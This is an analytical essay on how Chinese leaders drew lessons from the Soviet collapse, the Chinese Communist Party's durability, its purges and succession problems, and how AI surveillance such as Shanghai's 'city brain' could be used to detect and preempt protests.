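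Deng also drew an economic lesson, which had more effect on what he did next. After Romania's new rulers executed Ceauşescu in December 1989, he said that Chinese leaders would end up the same way unless their reforms made people better off. In 1992 he toured southern China to promote market reform and argued that the country had stayed stable after June 1989 only because reform had already raised living standards. *China Eyes the Soviet Demise*, Christopher Vassallo's study of three decades of party documents, follows this line of thought up to 2004, when the party adopted a decision on its own "ruling capacity" that treated economic reform as the way to avoid a slow decline.

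Jiang Zemin, who became the party's general secretary in 1989, was more concerned with defending socialism. In December 1991 he said that the Soviets had abandoned socialism, so it had not failed there. Two years earlier he had described both the Tiananmen protests and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe as examples of "historical nihilism", according to the political scientist Elizabeth Perry in Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues' *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*. Historical nihilism is the party's label for accounts of history that discredit the party, its heroes or its past. Sine defines it more bluntly as any interpretation of history that the current leadership dislikes.

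By the end of 1991, Deng and Jiang had between them blamed the Soviet collapse on Western subversion, low living standards, betrayal and bad history. Later leaders have added little to this list and have mostly argued about how much each cause mattered.

### Two schools of Chinese scholars

In 1996 Jiang called for research into the deeper causes of the collapse, and for the next fifteen years or so Chinese scholars had considerable freedom to pursue it. Zuo Fengrong, a historian of the Soviet Union at the Central Party School, describes the results in *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2022). More than forty specialists met in Shanghai in November 1997 for the first of several discussions. In 2001 the party's International Department held a seminar on the subject and invited American experts.

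Zuo sorts the scholars into two schools. Historians of the Soviet Union, who work mainly from Russian sources, blame the system. One of them, Gao Fang, wrote that Gorbachev was less responsible for the Soviet party's death than the "poison brewed by Stalin", by which he meant the concentration of power in one man and the growth of a privileged bureaucracy. Others examined the arms race, the queues for basic goods, and the policy of giving each nationality its own republic. Pan Zhiping argued that Stalin's nationality policy doomed the Soviet Union from its founding. Han Kedi studied American policy toward Moscow and concluded that peaceful evolution could not be the main cause of the collapse, because that policy had been so consistent over the decades.

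Scholars of Marxist theory blame the collapse on people and ideas. They argue that the Soviet party began to drift from Marxism under Khrushchev and betrayed it under Gorbachev, who let in rival ideologies and historical nihilism. They also mention the degeneration of Soviet officials. They advise strengthening ideological work and stamping out corruption, while the historians advise continuing to reform and staying away from the Soviet model.

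Zuo belongs to the historians' camp and makes a good point against the theorists. If a few traitors at the top destroyed the Soviet party, she asks, why did nobody else in it try to save it? But her side has lost influence. She dates the turning point to around 2011, the twentieth anniversary of the collapse, when the historians were publishing their best archival work but the theorists were reaching a much larger audience. Research has slowed since 2014. Five volumes of a nine-volume history of the Soviet Union appeared in 2013, but the other four had still not come out when she wrote.

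Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who has read much of this literature, says that Chinese scholars no longer study economic performance, ethnic mobilisation and military spending as causes of the collapse, as they did in the 1990s. They have also stopped comparing the Soviet Union with Eastern Europe and Mongolia, and they write less about why other communist parties survived. The decline in work on the surviving parties is odd, because a party hoping to survive might learn most from them.

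### Xi and the two films

In June 2006 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a government research institute, released an eight-part documentary on the fall of the Soviet Communist Party, and the Chinese Communist Party told members across the country to watch and discuss it. The first episode, available in English as Chinascope's *Preparing For Danger In Times Of Safety, Episode One*, is a history with Stalin as its hero. The narrator says that people who grew up hearing Khrushchev criticise Stalin later became the backbone of the movement that destroyed the Soviet party. He adds that the archives contain no record of any party organisation resisting when the authorities closed it down in 1991. The episode ends with Russia's decline afterwards, which would have shown Chinese officials watching in 2006 that they also had something to lose. Output fell by 52% over the 1990s, compared with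 22% during the Second World War, and life expectancy dropped by almost four years.

A later episode is entirely about the Soviet party's "privileged class". The script compares officials' greed to a cancer that the party protected until the people had abandoned the party.

Xi Jinping ran the Central Party School from 2007 until early in his time as leader, and according to Vassallo he commissioned a large study of the Soviet collapse while there. In December 2012, a month after taking charge of the party, he toured the south in imitation of Deng. Deng had used the Soviet example to argue for growth, but Xi used it to argue for ideological belief. He said the Soviet party had collapsed partly because its ideals had been shaken, and that when Gorbachev let it go "nobody was man enough" to resist.

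In a speech to the Central Committee in January 2013, Xi Jinping said that the Soviets had thrown people's thinking into chaos by repudiating their own history, including Lenin and Stalin. Party organisations then stopped functioning, he said, and the party lost control of the army and scattered like frightened animals. He made the same argument in 2018, noting that the Soviet party had 200,000 members when it took power, 2 million when it defeated Hitler, and nearly 20 million when it lost power.

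These numbers are Xi's best argument, and they fit what Kuran and Kotkin say about how hollow support for communist rule was. Millions of people belonged to the party, and hardly any of them acted to defend it. But "nobody" is an exaggeration, because the plotters of August 1991 tried to save the system. The 2006 documentary acknowledges their attempt and attributes its failure to weak conviction. It says much less about the soldiers who refused to carry it out.

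Perry thinks Xi probably got the idea of historical nihilism from Wang Huning, the party's leading ideologist. In a book on the United States, Wang had borrowed from *The Closing of the American Mind*, in which the conservative philosopher Allan Bloom complained that American universities no longer taught students to value the principles behind their democracy. If she is right, the party's main explanation of the Soviet collapse came partly from an American's worries about his own country. Chris Buckley of the New York Times, writing in the same collection, describes how the party translated foreign critiques of Soviet communism for restricted use in the 1960s. During the Cultural Revolution, these books spread among young people whom Mao had sent to the countryside. One of Buckley's friends hand-copied *The New Class*, Milovan Djilas's attack on the communist elite. Nobody knows whether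 Xi, who spent those years in a village, read any of them. Buckley's main point is that earlier Chinese leaders also brooded over Soviet failures, and that Xi is unusual only in how ideological his account is.

In early 2022, party officials across China watched a new 94-minute documentary called *Historical Nihilism and the Disintegration of the Soviet Union*. Li Shenming, a former vice-president of the Academy, was the lead author of both this film and the one from 2006. The new narration treats accounts of deaths under Stalin as greatly exaggerated. It blames Khrushchev for attacking Stalin, and Gorbachev for nearly everything else, including uncontrolled media, falsified textbooks and the opening of archives. It also lists cultural exchanges, charitable foundations and the Nobel Prizes among the instruments the West supposedly used. Sine compared the two scripts and found that the later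 one doesn't mention corruption or a privileged class.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate because, as Sine points out, the 2006 series also defended Stalin, attacked non-governmental organisations and ended by blaming Western infiltration. But it devoted an episode to decay inside the party, which had no equivalent in 2022.

The leaders probably had not changed their minds. In January 2021, a year before the screenings, Xi told a seminar that a major cause of the collapse was that the Soviet party had become "a privileged bureaucratic group that only protected its own interests". Li Shenming's January 2023 essay, *The Fundamental Reasons, Lessons, and Insights*, again lists corruption and the privileged class among the causes. Sine argues that the film reflects what the leaders want junior officials to think about. In 2006 they wanted officials to worry about bribery. By 2022, after nearly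 ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign, they wanted officials ready for an ideological contest with the West. The leaders may also have found it awkward to tell officials that privilege destroys communist parties when Xi had led the Chinese party for a decade.

Neil Thomas, an analyst of Chinese politics, saw the 2021 remark as a sign that Xi's thinking had shifted from ideology toward institutions and popular welfare. He connected it with "common prosperity", a programme against inequality that Xi promoted later that year. One passage is weak evidence for such a shift, and the film that followed returned to ideology.

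### From lessons to policies

Xi himself has linked some of the party's policies to its fear of collapsing as the Soviet Union did. Party writers have made the link for others, often after the fact, and outsiders are guessing when they attribute the rest to that fear.

Xinjiang, the western region with a large Muslim population, is the clearest case of China's leaders applying a lesson from the Soviet collapse. In speeches there in 2014, which later leaked, Xi said that economic investment alone would not stop separatism. He noted that the Baltic republics had been among the richest in the Soviet Union and were still the first to want to leave. This is a fair reading of Soviet history and agrees with Beissinger's data on protests, but Xi used it to justify a brutal crackdown.

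The lesson about party control of the army is also well documented, since Xi named the loss of that control as a cause of the collapse in January 2013. According to Li Shenming, Gorbachev abolished the army's central political department, ended political vetting for promotions, and in March 1990 moved supreme command from the party to the new office of president. Li thinks this is why troops disobeyed the coup plotters in August 1991. But the Chinese party had insisted on commanding its own army long before 1991, so the Soviet example can only have strengthened that rule.

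Party writers also use the Soviet collapse to justify China's refusal to open up politically. Li argues that "constitutional democracy" brought down the Soviet Union, beginning with the amendment that removed the party's leading role from the constitution. He praises China's 2018 amendment, which wrote the party's leadership into the first article of its constitution. An article summarised by Chinascope from *Qiushi*, the party's main journal, blamed the same Soviet amendment, along with a law on press freedom and the privatisation of state companies. But Deng already opposed political opening before the Soviet Union ended, having sent the army into Beijing two and a half years earlier.

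The Soviet lesson is a likely motive for the 2018 law that protects the reputation of heroes and martyrs, since Xi had attacked historical nihilism five years before it passed. Li also connects the two, though he was writing five years after the law passed. He tells the story of Alexander Matrosov, a 19-year-old soldier who blocked a German machine gun with his body in 1943. In the Gorbachev years, journalists and others called Matrosov a juvenile delinquent and questioned whether the feat was possible. Li compares this with Chinese rumours about Huang Jiguang, who became famous for doing the same thing in Korea, and presents the law as the remedy.

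In 2013 the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates corrupt officials, co-produced another of Li's documentaries on the Soviet collapse, according to the South China Morning Post. The Moscow Times' *Film About Soviet Collapse Used to Enforce Party Discipline in China* (2013) adds that officials had to watch it and that dozens of political meetings included a screening. The people running the anti-corruption campaign evidently found the Soviet story useful. It is harder to say whether the story caused the campaign, because Xi had plenty of other reasons to want one, including the chance to remove rivals.

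China's limits on foreign non-governmental organisations have the weakest link to the Soviet collapse. Li complains at length about the foundation that the financier George Soros opened in Moscow in 1987, and Sine thinks the 2022 film reinforces the restrictions. But the restrictions predate the film, and Kotkin suggests that the fear behind them has a more recent source than the Soviet collapse. He thinks Xi most dreads a "colour revolution", the name for the popular uprisings that overthrew governments in several former Soviet republics in the 2000s.

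Vassallo concludes that Deng and Xi each shaped their explanations of the collapse to suit the politics of the moment, and the record supports him. Deng used the collapse to justify faster market reform in 1992, and Xi used it to justify tighter discipline in 2012, so it probably did not determine either policy.

### Does studying a collapse prevent one?

People who discount the Soviet precedent often reason that China's leaders have studied it and so will avoid repeating it. Kotkin gives the strongest grounds for this view. He told Patel that if Gorbachev had not gone first, China might have tried political reform itself. The party would then have unraveled or needed a much bigger crackdown than the one in June 1989. After seeing what happened in Moscow, Chinese leaders regard political opening as suicide.

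The conduct of China's leaders fits this conclusion. In the reform era, the party allowed competitive elections in some villages, but these petered out once they began to weaken its monopoly on power. In 2020, Xi suppressed Hong Kong's much freer political system. Kotkin thinks that system alarmed Xi mainly because it showed Chinese people an alternative, and less because of anything it could do to the mainland. Ruling out reform from above helps protect the party, since in Djuve and colleagues' data such reform ends regimes nearly as often as coups do.

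But the Soviet leaders had learned this lesson too, from Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and after 1968 they kept to it for 17 years. Then their party chose as its leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose closest friend from university, Zdeněk Mlynář, had been one of the leaders of the Prague Spring. Li Shenming treats this friendship as a sign of a Western plot. A simpler explanation is that Brezhnev's generation could not pass on its fear to a younger man who believed in the humane communism that Mlynář had attempted. Xi can make every official watch a film about Gorbachev, but he cannot tell which of them secretly sympathise with Gorbachev.

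The lesson Soviet leaders drew from the Prague Spring of 1968 also hurt them. To avoid a repeat, they ruled out political reform and grew nervous about economic reform. This helped cause the stagnation that persuaded Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, that something had to change.

China's leaders are in a better position than Soviet leaders were, because Deng reformed the economy without giving up the party's monopoly. Yet Kotkin thinks they face a version of the same problem. Private wealth gives people power that the party does not control, and he cites Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, as the sort of person it worries about. The party may lose control if it restrains such people too little, but it loses growth and jobs if it restrains them too much. The common prosperity programme was a small example, which the party paused after it unnerved business and shook the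 markets. The lessons Deng and Xi drew from the Soviet collapse imply opposite policies here, and further study will not show which is right for a given year.

The quality of Chinese research on the collapse is also doubtful. Dimitrov observes that the official account has narrowed to one case and one cause, and that its accuracy hardly matters to the people who promote it, because its purpose is to send a message. Li's 2023 essay supports this. Li, the man behind the party's training films on the collapse, repeats claims that British and American intelligence helped put Gorbachev in power, and that Gorbachev and Yeltsin were among more than 400 senior Soviet officials who joined the Freemasons or bodies linked to them. Thomas notes that none of the Chinese authors he read discusses Xi's own statements on the subject, probably out of caution. If scholars are afraid to disagree with Xi, their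 work is less useful to a party that wants to know why the Soviet party fell.

Training material for junior officials is poor evidence of what the leadership believes in private. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people, may have much better analyses that nobody outside has seen. Even a bad explanation can produce an effective policy. Historical nihilism does not explain the Soviet collapse very well, but *glasnost* was essential to it, and a party that censors history to stop nihilism will also prevent a Chinese *glasnost*.

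The party's study of the collapse has probably made it less likely that a well-meaning leader will open up the system and lose control of it. It offers much less protection against an economic slump, a split among the leaders or a disputed succession, which the official account either neglects or blames on a lack of faith. The party's survival since 1991 does not prove that the study helped, because several other communist parties have also survived.

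### The Soviet lesson and AI

Kotkin thinks the temptation that drew Soviet leaders to computerised planning is stronger for China's leaders, who won't open up politically. Technology might restore growth, help them manage an ageing population, and let them detect opposition before it forms. The Soviet attempt failed, he says, although he admits that one failure does not prove much.

This is a historian's comparison, and there is little sign that China's leaders make it. The best public evidence comes from the Politburo's collective study sessions, where an expert lectures and Xi then gives a speech. The state news agency publishes a summary, or readout, of each session.

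On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. The readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about industry and science. Xi called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, more self-reliance, wider use of AI in manufacturing and research, and AI education at every level of schooling. He also said AI brings unprecedented risks, and asked for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep it safe and controllable. The readout contains nothing about the Soviet Union, dissent, protest or surveillance of the public.

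The session of 28 November 2025, on governing the internet, came closer to the subject. In *Xi Jinping*, an article in the magazine Bitter Winter, Hu Zimo (2025) describes it as a blueprint for "preemptive repression", in which AI would find and neutralise discontent before it turned into protest. The phrases Hu quotes from the official text are much milder. Xi called internet governance important for national development and security, wanted AI to help officials "better understand public opinion", and asked for a crackdown on businesses that profit from online rumour and sensation. Understanding public opinion could include spotting dissidents early, and the party's record suggests that it does. It could also include learning about everyday grievances, such as anger over pensions. The predictive policing of dissent is Hu's interpretation, and so is the claim that the party now sees AI as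 a condition of its survival. None of the passages Hu quotes mentions the Soviet collapse.

This silence proves little, because readouts are short and written for publication. Xi's January 2013 speech, which included a passage on the Soviet party's loss of the army, became public in full only in 2019. Wang Xiangwei, in *Xi Jinping’s speech shows China’s Communist Party is still haunted*, noted that it came out as the People's Republic approached its seventieth anniversary, which the Soviet Union never reached. If Xi told his colleagues in 2025 that AI could spare them Gorbachev's fate, his remarks may not become public until the 2030s.

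## How China differs from the late Soviet Union, apart from AI

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, three years longer than the Soviet party did, and for most of that time it had little or no AI. It survived the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution, Mao's death and the crisis of 1989 with paper files, informers and soldiers. Judging how much AI adds to the party's chances of staying in power requires some idea of how long it would have lasted without AI.

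### Markets, trade and the army

The Soviet state owned nearly everything until the late 1980s. In China, by the government's rule of thumb, private firms produce more than 60% of output and provide more than 80% of urban jobs. Chinese families can buy goods that were often scarce in the Soviet Union, such as medicine and children's clothes. China's typical problem is oversupply, with too many firms making electric cars and solar panels and cutting prices until hardly any earn a profit. Officially, the economy grew by 5% in 2025. Some outside economists think the true figure was much lower, but even half the official rate would exceed the Soviet rate of the early 1980s.

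The political scientist Jennifer Lind points out in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) that Soviet output never reached half of America's, while China's already equals America's by some measures. Those measures adjust for China's lower prices; at market exchange rates, China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's.

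The Soviet Union traded largely with other communist countries and sold the West mostly oil and gas. China sells manufactured goods to almost everyone, and in 2025 its exports exceeded its imports by about $1.2 trillion. It also gained technology through trade, as Chinese engineers learned from foreign companies that built factories there, whereas Western governments kept their advanced technology from the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. But because China needs foreign customers and imported oil, other countries have leverage over it that they never had over the Soviet Union. Its trade truce with the United States runs only until 10 January 2027.

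China's defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), or about 1.4% of national output. Outsiders suspect that the official budget leaves a lot out, but even doubling it would keep it below 3% of output, compared with 15% or more in the Soviet Union. China also has no dependent governments like the Soviet Union's in Eastern Europe, which it would have to keep under control and whose fall could inspire its own citizens to seek change.

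### One nation or fifteen republics

Russians made up barely half of the Soviet population in the 1989 census, while the Han, China's majority ethnic group, made up 91% of its population in the 2020 census. The Soviet constitution gave each republic the right to secede, but China's constitution calls Tibet, Xinjiang and the other autonomous areas inseparable parts of the country.

Geddes and colleagues list five communist states that ceased to exist in the few years after 1988. East Germany and South Yemen each merged with the other half of a divided nation. The other three, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, were the only communist countries organised as federations of national republics. China never adopted that structure, and it has no equivalent of the Russian republic, whose elected president could challenge the central government from the same city.

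China's ethnic homogeneity protects the country from breaking up, but it does much less to protect the Communist Party. Poland and Hungary were about as homogeneous as China, and both had non-communist governments by mid-1990.

### How long party regimes last

The Chinese Communist Party was built like the Soviet one. It has 101 million members, according to The Irish Times' *Anti-corruption purge of China’s Communist Party is a campaign without end* (2026), or about 7% of the population. The Soviet party had nearly 20 million members, also about 7%. Xi has complained that few of them defended the party despite its size, and the same could one day be true of his own party.

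Still, being a party regime helps a dictatorship last. Geddes and colleagues studied 280 dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They classified each regime by whether a party, the officer corps, a royal family or one man controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. The median dictatorship lasted 14 years. The median was only 8 years for military regimes and for personalist regimes, those controlled by one man, while party regimes and monarchies typically lasted more than 20. The usual explanation is that a party gives ambitious people a reason to wait, because an official who loses a power struggle this year may win the next one if the party survives to promote him.

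Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, think that how a regime came to power matters more than whether it has a ruling party. Having a party isn't enough, since Ghana's fell at once when officers moved against it in 1966. Out of 355 dictatorships since 1900, they identified twenty that began in a social revolution, meaning that a mass movement violently overthrew the old order, the state collapsed, and the new rulers set about remaking society. Of these, 71% lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the rest. If the risk of falling were the same every year, it would be a little over 1% a year for revolutionary regimes and between 5% and 6% for the others. The gap remained after they controlled for income, growth, oil and the type of dictatorship. Even among party regimes, those with revolutionary origins were less than half as likely to fall in a given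 year.

Their explanation is that radical policies provoke war. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. War destroyed some of the regimes, including the Khmer Rouge, which fell when Vietnam invaded Cambodia. Those that survived had leaders who were afraid to split, an army and police that they had built themselves, and few rivals left alive or in the country. These features protect against elite splits, coups and revolts, respectively, which are common ways for regimes to end. China fits the pattern well, although much of its fighting came before 1949. The People's Liberation Army began as the party's own guerrilla force, and the rival Nationalists fled to Taiwan.

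Twenty cases is a small sample, and it includes the Soviet Union. In 1985 a researcher with these figures would have considered the Soviet Union about as safe as China looks now. The theory may also explain why it collapsed anyway, because the people hardened by war eventually die. Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader born after the revolution, and Xi, born in 1953, is the first Chinese leader born after 1949. Xi has so far drawn the opposite conclusion from Gorbachev about how to save the party, but the theory gives no reason to think that his successor must do the same.

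### The king's dilemma

In 1968 the political scientist Samuel Huntington described the "king's dilemma" facing modernising monarchs. Schools, cities and industry create people who want a share of power, and a king who shares it may lose his throne. Lind applies this dilemma to innovation. A dictator can keep tight control and accept stagnation, or loosen control and risk being overthrown. In the 1990s many observers thought China would have to choose, because developing new technology seemed to require free discussion, secure property and honest officials.

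China found a way out that Lind calls "smart authoritarianism". The party kept political control but opened up selectively. It paid for universities, let students and scientists work abroad, kept prices stable enough to reassure investors, and tolerated private companies and some private media under supervision. It also moved from open violence to quieter, more selective repression, sometimes hiring thugs so that officials could deny involvement. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Germany, France and Japan.

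Most of this dates from before the party had useful AI, which Lind treats as a recent addition to its methods of control. If she is right, good policy explains much of the party's resilience over the past thirty years, and writers who attribute all of it to surveillance technology overstate the technology's role.

Two of Lind's own examples show that smart policy can make a dictatorship rich without making it permanent. She mentions Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as dictatorships that managed early growth well, but South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, after growth had produced the educated middle class that Huntington's kings feared. It is also unclear how smart China's authoritarianism still is. Several of the freedoms on Lind's list were wider under Xi's predecessors, and the party could stop tolerating useful people it doesn't control.

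### Debt, age and slower growth

China's economy grew by around 10% a year for three decades, and now grows at half that rate, according to official figures. Deng thought rising living standards had saved the party in 1989, so a long slowdown ought to worry his successors.

Local governments are in the worst position. For years they sold land to developers and borrowed through companies that kept the debt off their books. After the property market slumped in 2021, land sales fell sharply, but the governments still had the debts. The finance ministry put these hidden debts at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, and the International Monetary Fund's broader estimates are several times higher. In late 2024 Beijing approved 10 trillion yuan of official borrowing to replace part of them. A town that cannot pay its creditors also struggles to pay its teachers and police, and the party would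 need the police if the teachers protested.

But Eastern Europe's communist governments struggled with debts to Western banks in dollars and marks, while Chinese local governments owe mostly yuan, mostly to state-controlled banks. The party can therefore extend the loans and spread the losses over many years. The likely result is a long period of weak growth rather than a sudden panic.

Ageing is an even slower problem and harder to reverse. China recorded 7.9 million births in 2025, fewer than half as many as in 2016, and its population has been shrinking since 2022. More than a fifth of its people are over 60. The government has begun to raise the retirement age, which had not changed since the 1950s. Ageing will strain pensions and slow growth further, but it may also make revolt less likely, because the people who join mass protests and fight the police are mostly young.

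Lind acknowledges these problems and replies that the party has dealt with daunting ones before, such as pollution and public anger at its Covid controls. That record is fair evidence of the party's competence, but weaker evidence that it will overcome its demographic problems, because nobody has found a way to increase the number of young adults that is comparable to closing factories to clean up the air.

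### The purges

Xi's discipline campaign has reached the top of the army. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 investigators detained Zhang Youxia, the most senior general and the son of a revolutionary commander, along with Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The army's newspaper accused the two of damaging Xi's authority. Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a specialist in discipline rather than operations, are the only members left of the seven the commission had in 2022.

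The civilian leadership has lost members too. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* reports that only 279 of the 376 people named to the Central Committee four years earlier attended its October 2026 meeting. The absence rate was the highest since Mao. A column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that on 24 November investigators opened a case against Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, whom some had seen as a possible successor to Xi. He would be the fourth member of the current Politburo to fall.

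Two essays in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 argued that the purges, which from outside look like a sign of a regime in trouble, may be making the party stronger. Thomas and Wang (2026), in *Xi's Forever Purge*, think Xi is using them to make officials do their jobs, not only to remove rivals. Discipline officials opened more than a million cases in 2025, nearly seven times as many as in 2012, and most had nothing to do with struggles at the top. The essay cites a study of buildings damaged in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which found that those built while local officials had hometown ties to their superiors were 75% more likely to collapse. Breaking up such networks would save lives and give people one less reason to hate the party.

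The other essay, which the Romanian outlet Digi24 reported at length, distinguishes purging from "rectification", a practice the party has used for almost a century. An official accused of straying writes a confession. The party checks it against his file and his colleagues' statements, chooses a penalty from a graded scale, and usually keeps him on. It also keeps a record of everything in case it needs to use it later. Qin Gang, whom Xi removed as foreign minister in 2023, reportedly kept his party membership and got a junior job at a publishing house, whereas Stalin would have had him shot. Officials have less reason to fight back when they can hope for forgiveness, and the party's records on them give them good reason to behave.

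The history of other revolutionary regimes supports this. Levitsky and Way argue that Stalin's and Mao's purges are evidence of a united elite, because they would have split a divided one. Nobody has openly resisted Xi either. But if every arrest counted as proof of strength, the argument could not be tested. A failed arrest, or a unit that moved to protect its general, would be evidence against it, and there has been no confirmed case of either.

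But the purges have also caused problems. The party chose the current Central Committee in 2022, after ten years of Xi's campaign, yet about a fifth of its full members have since been expelled, according to an estimate by Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore in The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. Either the vetting does not work or the standard for loyalty keeps rising. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, a China scholar at the University of Zurich, told the same newspaper that officials now face punishment both for mistakes and for doing nothing. They respond by documenting everything and reporting the numbers their superiors want. Wuthnow (2026) argues in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* that Xi can remove any army commander but has not been able to make the officer corps follow his instructions.

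Kotkin is more sceptical about men like Xi. In his essay on strongmen, he argues that such rulers depend on security services whose members have the means to bring them down. The rulers therefore set agencies with overlapping duties against each other, which breeds hatred within the services and makes them prone to sudden mass desertion. He writes that such regimes last far longer than people expect but stay fragile throughout. This claim is difficult to test because both a long calm and a quick collapse would fit it.

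The purges probably reduce the risk of a coup for now. Insiders have removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, but they need to trust one another before they can act together. A Chinese general in late 2026 has a stronger motive to act than he had five years ago, but far fewer colleagues he would trust enough to approach.

### After Xi

In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had handed over power on schedule after ten years as party leader. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022, filled the top bodies with his own people and named no successor. He will be 74 at the party congress in late 2027, where analysts expect him to take a fourth term, and would be 79 at the end of that term.

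These changes move China toward personalist rule, a less durable kind of dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues found that leaders fall much more often than regimes do under party rule, so the regime usually outlasts the leader. In personalist regimes, the two rates are nearly the same. Personalist rulers also have more reason to cling to office, because 69% of them went into exile, were imprisoned or died violently after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes. China under Xi is not a purely personalist dictatorship, and the party survived Mao, who had even fewer restraints on him. But statistics about long-lived party regimes describe China less well under Xi than under Hu.

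Thomas and Wang see the discipline campaign as Xi's attempt to make succession matter less by building a party that would run properly under any leader. They concede that such a centralised system might not outlast him. The essay that Digi24 reported on is more pessimistic, and describes succession as the one problem that the campaign cannot solve and may make worse. This seems right, because whoever controls the discipline system after Xi can destroy the other contenders, so each contender has a reason to seize it first.

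Communist rule survived the power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. Within four months of Stalin's death in 1953, his colleagues arrested the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and later had him shot. Within a month of Mao's death in 1976, his successors arrested his widow and three of her allies. In both countries, the eventual winner took the country in a direction the dead leader would have hated. Xi's death or retirement may therefore be more likely to end his version of party rule than party rule itself.

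### Collapses that did not come

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in Shanghai, published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001. He argued that the state banks were insolvent, that state companies were hopeless, and that joining the World Trade Organization would expose both to competition they couldn't survive. He predicted that the Communist Party would fall within about ten years. At the end of 2011 he conceded that he had been wrong and predicted that it would fall in 2012 instead.

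Chang was right about the banks, but he underestimated the government's ability to rescue them. It moved their bad loans elsewhere and supplied new capital, while exports boomed and the economy more than doubled in size. The government could handle today's local debts in a similar way, though growth of 10% made the last rescue much easier.

David Shambaugh's prediction was harder to dismiss, because he had spent decades studying the party and had earlier written about how well it adapted. In March 2015 he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the endgame of communist rule had begun. The signs he cited included rich people moving abroad, harsher repression, corruption, a stalling economy and officials who only went through the motions. He set no date and expected a slow, messy decline. Eleven years later most of these signs are still visible. In October 2026, for example, Anthony Saich of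 Harvard was still describing local officials who feign compliance. But the party is still in power, so the signs evidently do not predict a collapse within any useful period.

These failures are good evidence against the idea that the party has been on the brink since 2001, but weaker evidence about the next 25 years. A regime with a 10% chance of falling each year would survive 25 years only about 7% of the time, so a risk that high now looks very unlikely. With a yearly risk of 5%, it would still survive about 28% of the time. Even a yearly risk of 1%, roughly the figure for revolutionary regimes, adds up to a 22% chance of falling within 25 years.

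Early predictions of Soviet collapse also appeared to fail. In 1970 the dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay in the West asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to break it apart, with the Baltic, the Caucasus and Ukraine among the first regions to leave. The war never came and the Soviet Union survived past 1984, so his forecast looked completely wrong until about 1989.

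## AI surveillance and the prevention of protest

Protests are common in China. Most are about local grievances such as unpaid wages, and for decades the police contained them with informers, paper files and force. The Communist Party has more to fear from a protest that spreads faster than the police can respond, as the Monday marches in Leipzig did in 1989. AI could help the party most at the start, before anyone has joined the person who has the idea for a protest.

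### From a message to a police visit

Suppose a factory closes owing its workers three months' wages, and one of them writes in a group chat that they should all meet outside the labour bureau on Monday morning.

To prevent a protest, a surveillance system first needs data about the people who might join it. Chat companies have their messages, phone networks record their locations, cameras film their streets, and railways keep records of their journeys. Such records existed long before modern AI, but different organizations held them and nobody had time to read most of them. Software can now match these records to one person, for example by comparing a face on camera with the photograph on an identity card.

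A program then gives her a risk score. It might add points for the message, for the size of the group chat, and for an earlier trip to a petition office, where citizens complain about officials. If her score passes a threshold the police have chosen, the system alerts them. They can tell the chat company to delete the message, or send an officer to her flat on Sunday evening to ask about her plans for the week.

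If the visit frightens her into staying at home, the protest may never happen. In Granovetter's group of ten, she is the person who will go out even if nobody else does, and none of the other nine will go unless she does. If the police only delete her message, she may still go to the labour bureau, but she will probably stand there alone. If some of her colleagues turn up, cameras can raise an alarm when the crowd is thirty people, before it grows to three thousand. If the crowd grows anyway, the police can identify the people in it afterwards and visit them one by one, which gives each of them a reason to wait for a larger crowd before joining next time.

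Surveillance also affects people whom the police never contact. Someone who believes, rightly or wrongly, that a camera will recognise him will wait for a larger crowd before joining a protest, and until then he will go on pretending to support the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard might be watching any inmate at any time. They think dictatorships get far more obedience from the bluff than their actual monitoring would produce. Police forces and the companies that supply them therefore have good reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, and much of the evidence about those systems comes from these same police forces and companies.

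### What the Chinese police have bought

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen et al., 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the "city brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The system tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to violations of rubbish rules, and Western media reported in 2021 that it had at least 290,000 cameras. A 2023 procurement document for one town in the district specifies software that will detect gathering crowds and trigger alarms, which the town can pass up to the city brain. The software is also meant to catch illegally parked cars and unlicensed street vendors. The document does not define what kind of crowd should trigger an alarm.

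A police newspaper reported that a similar system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street in 2020 and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025, the city announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to help process its data. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year, often mentioning risk prediction and dispatching officers. But Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in these systems is at an early stage.

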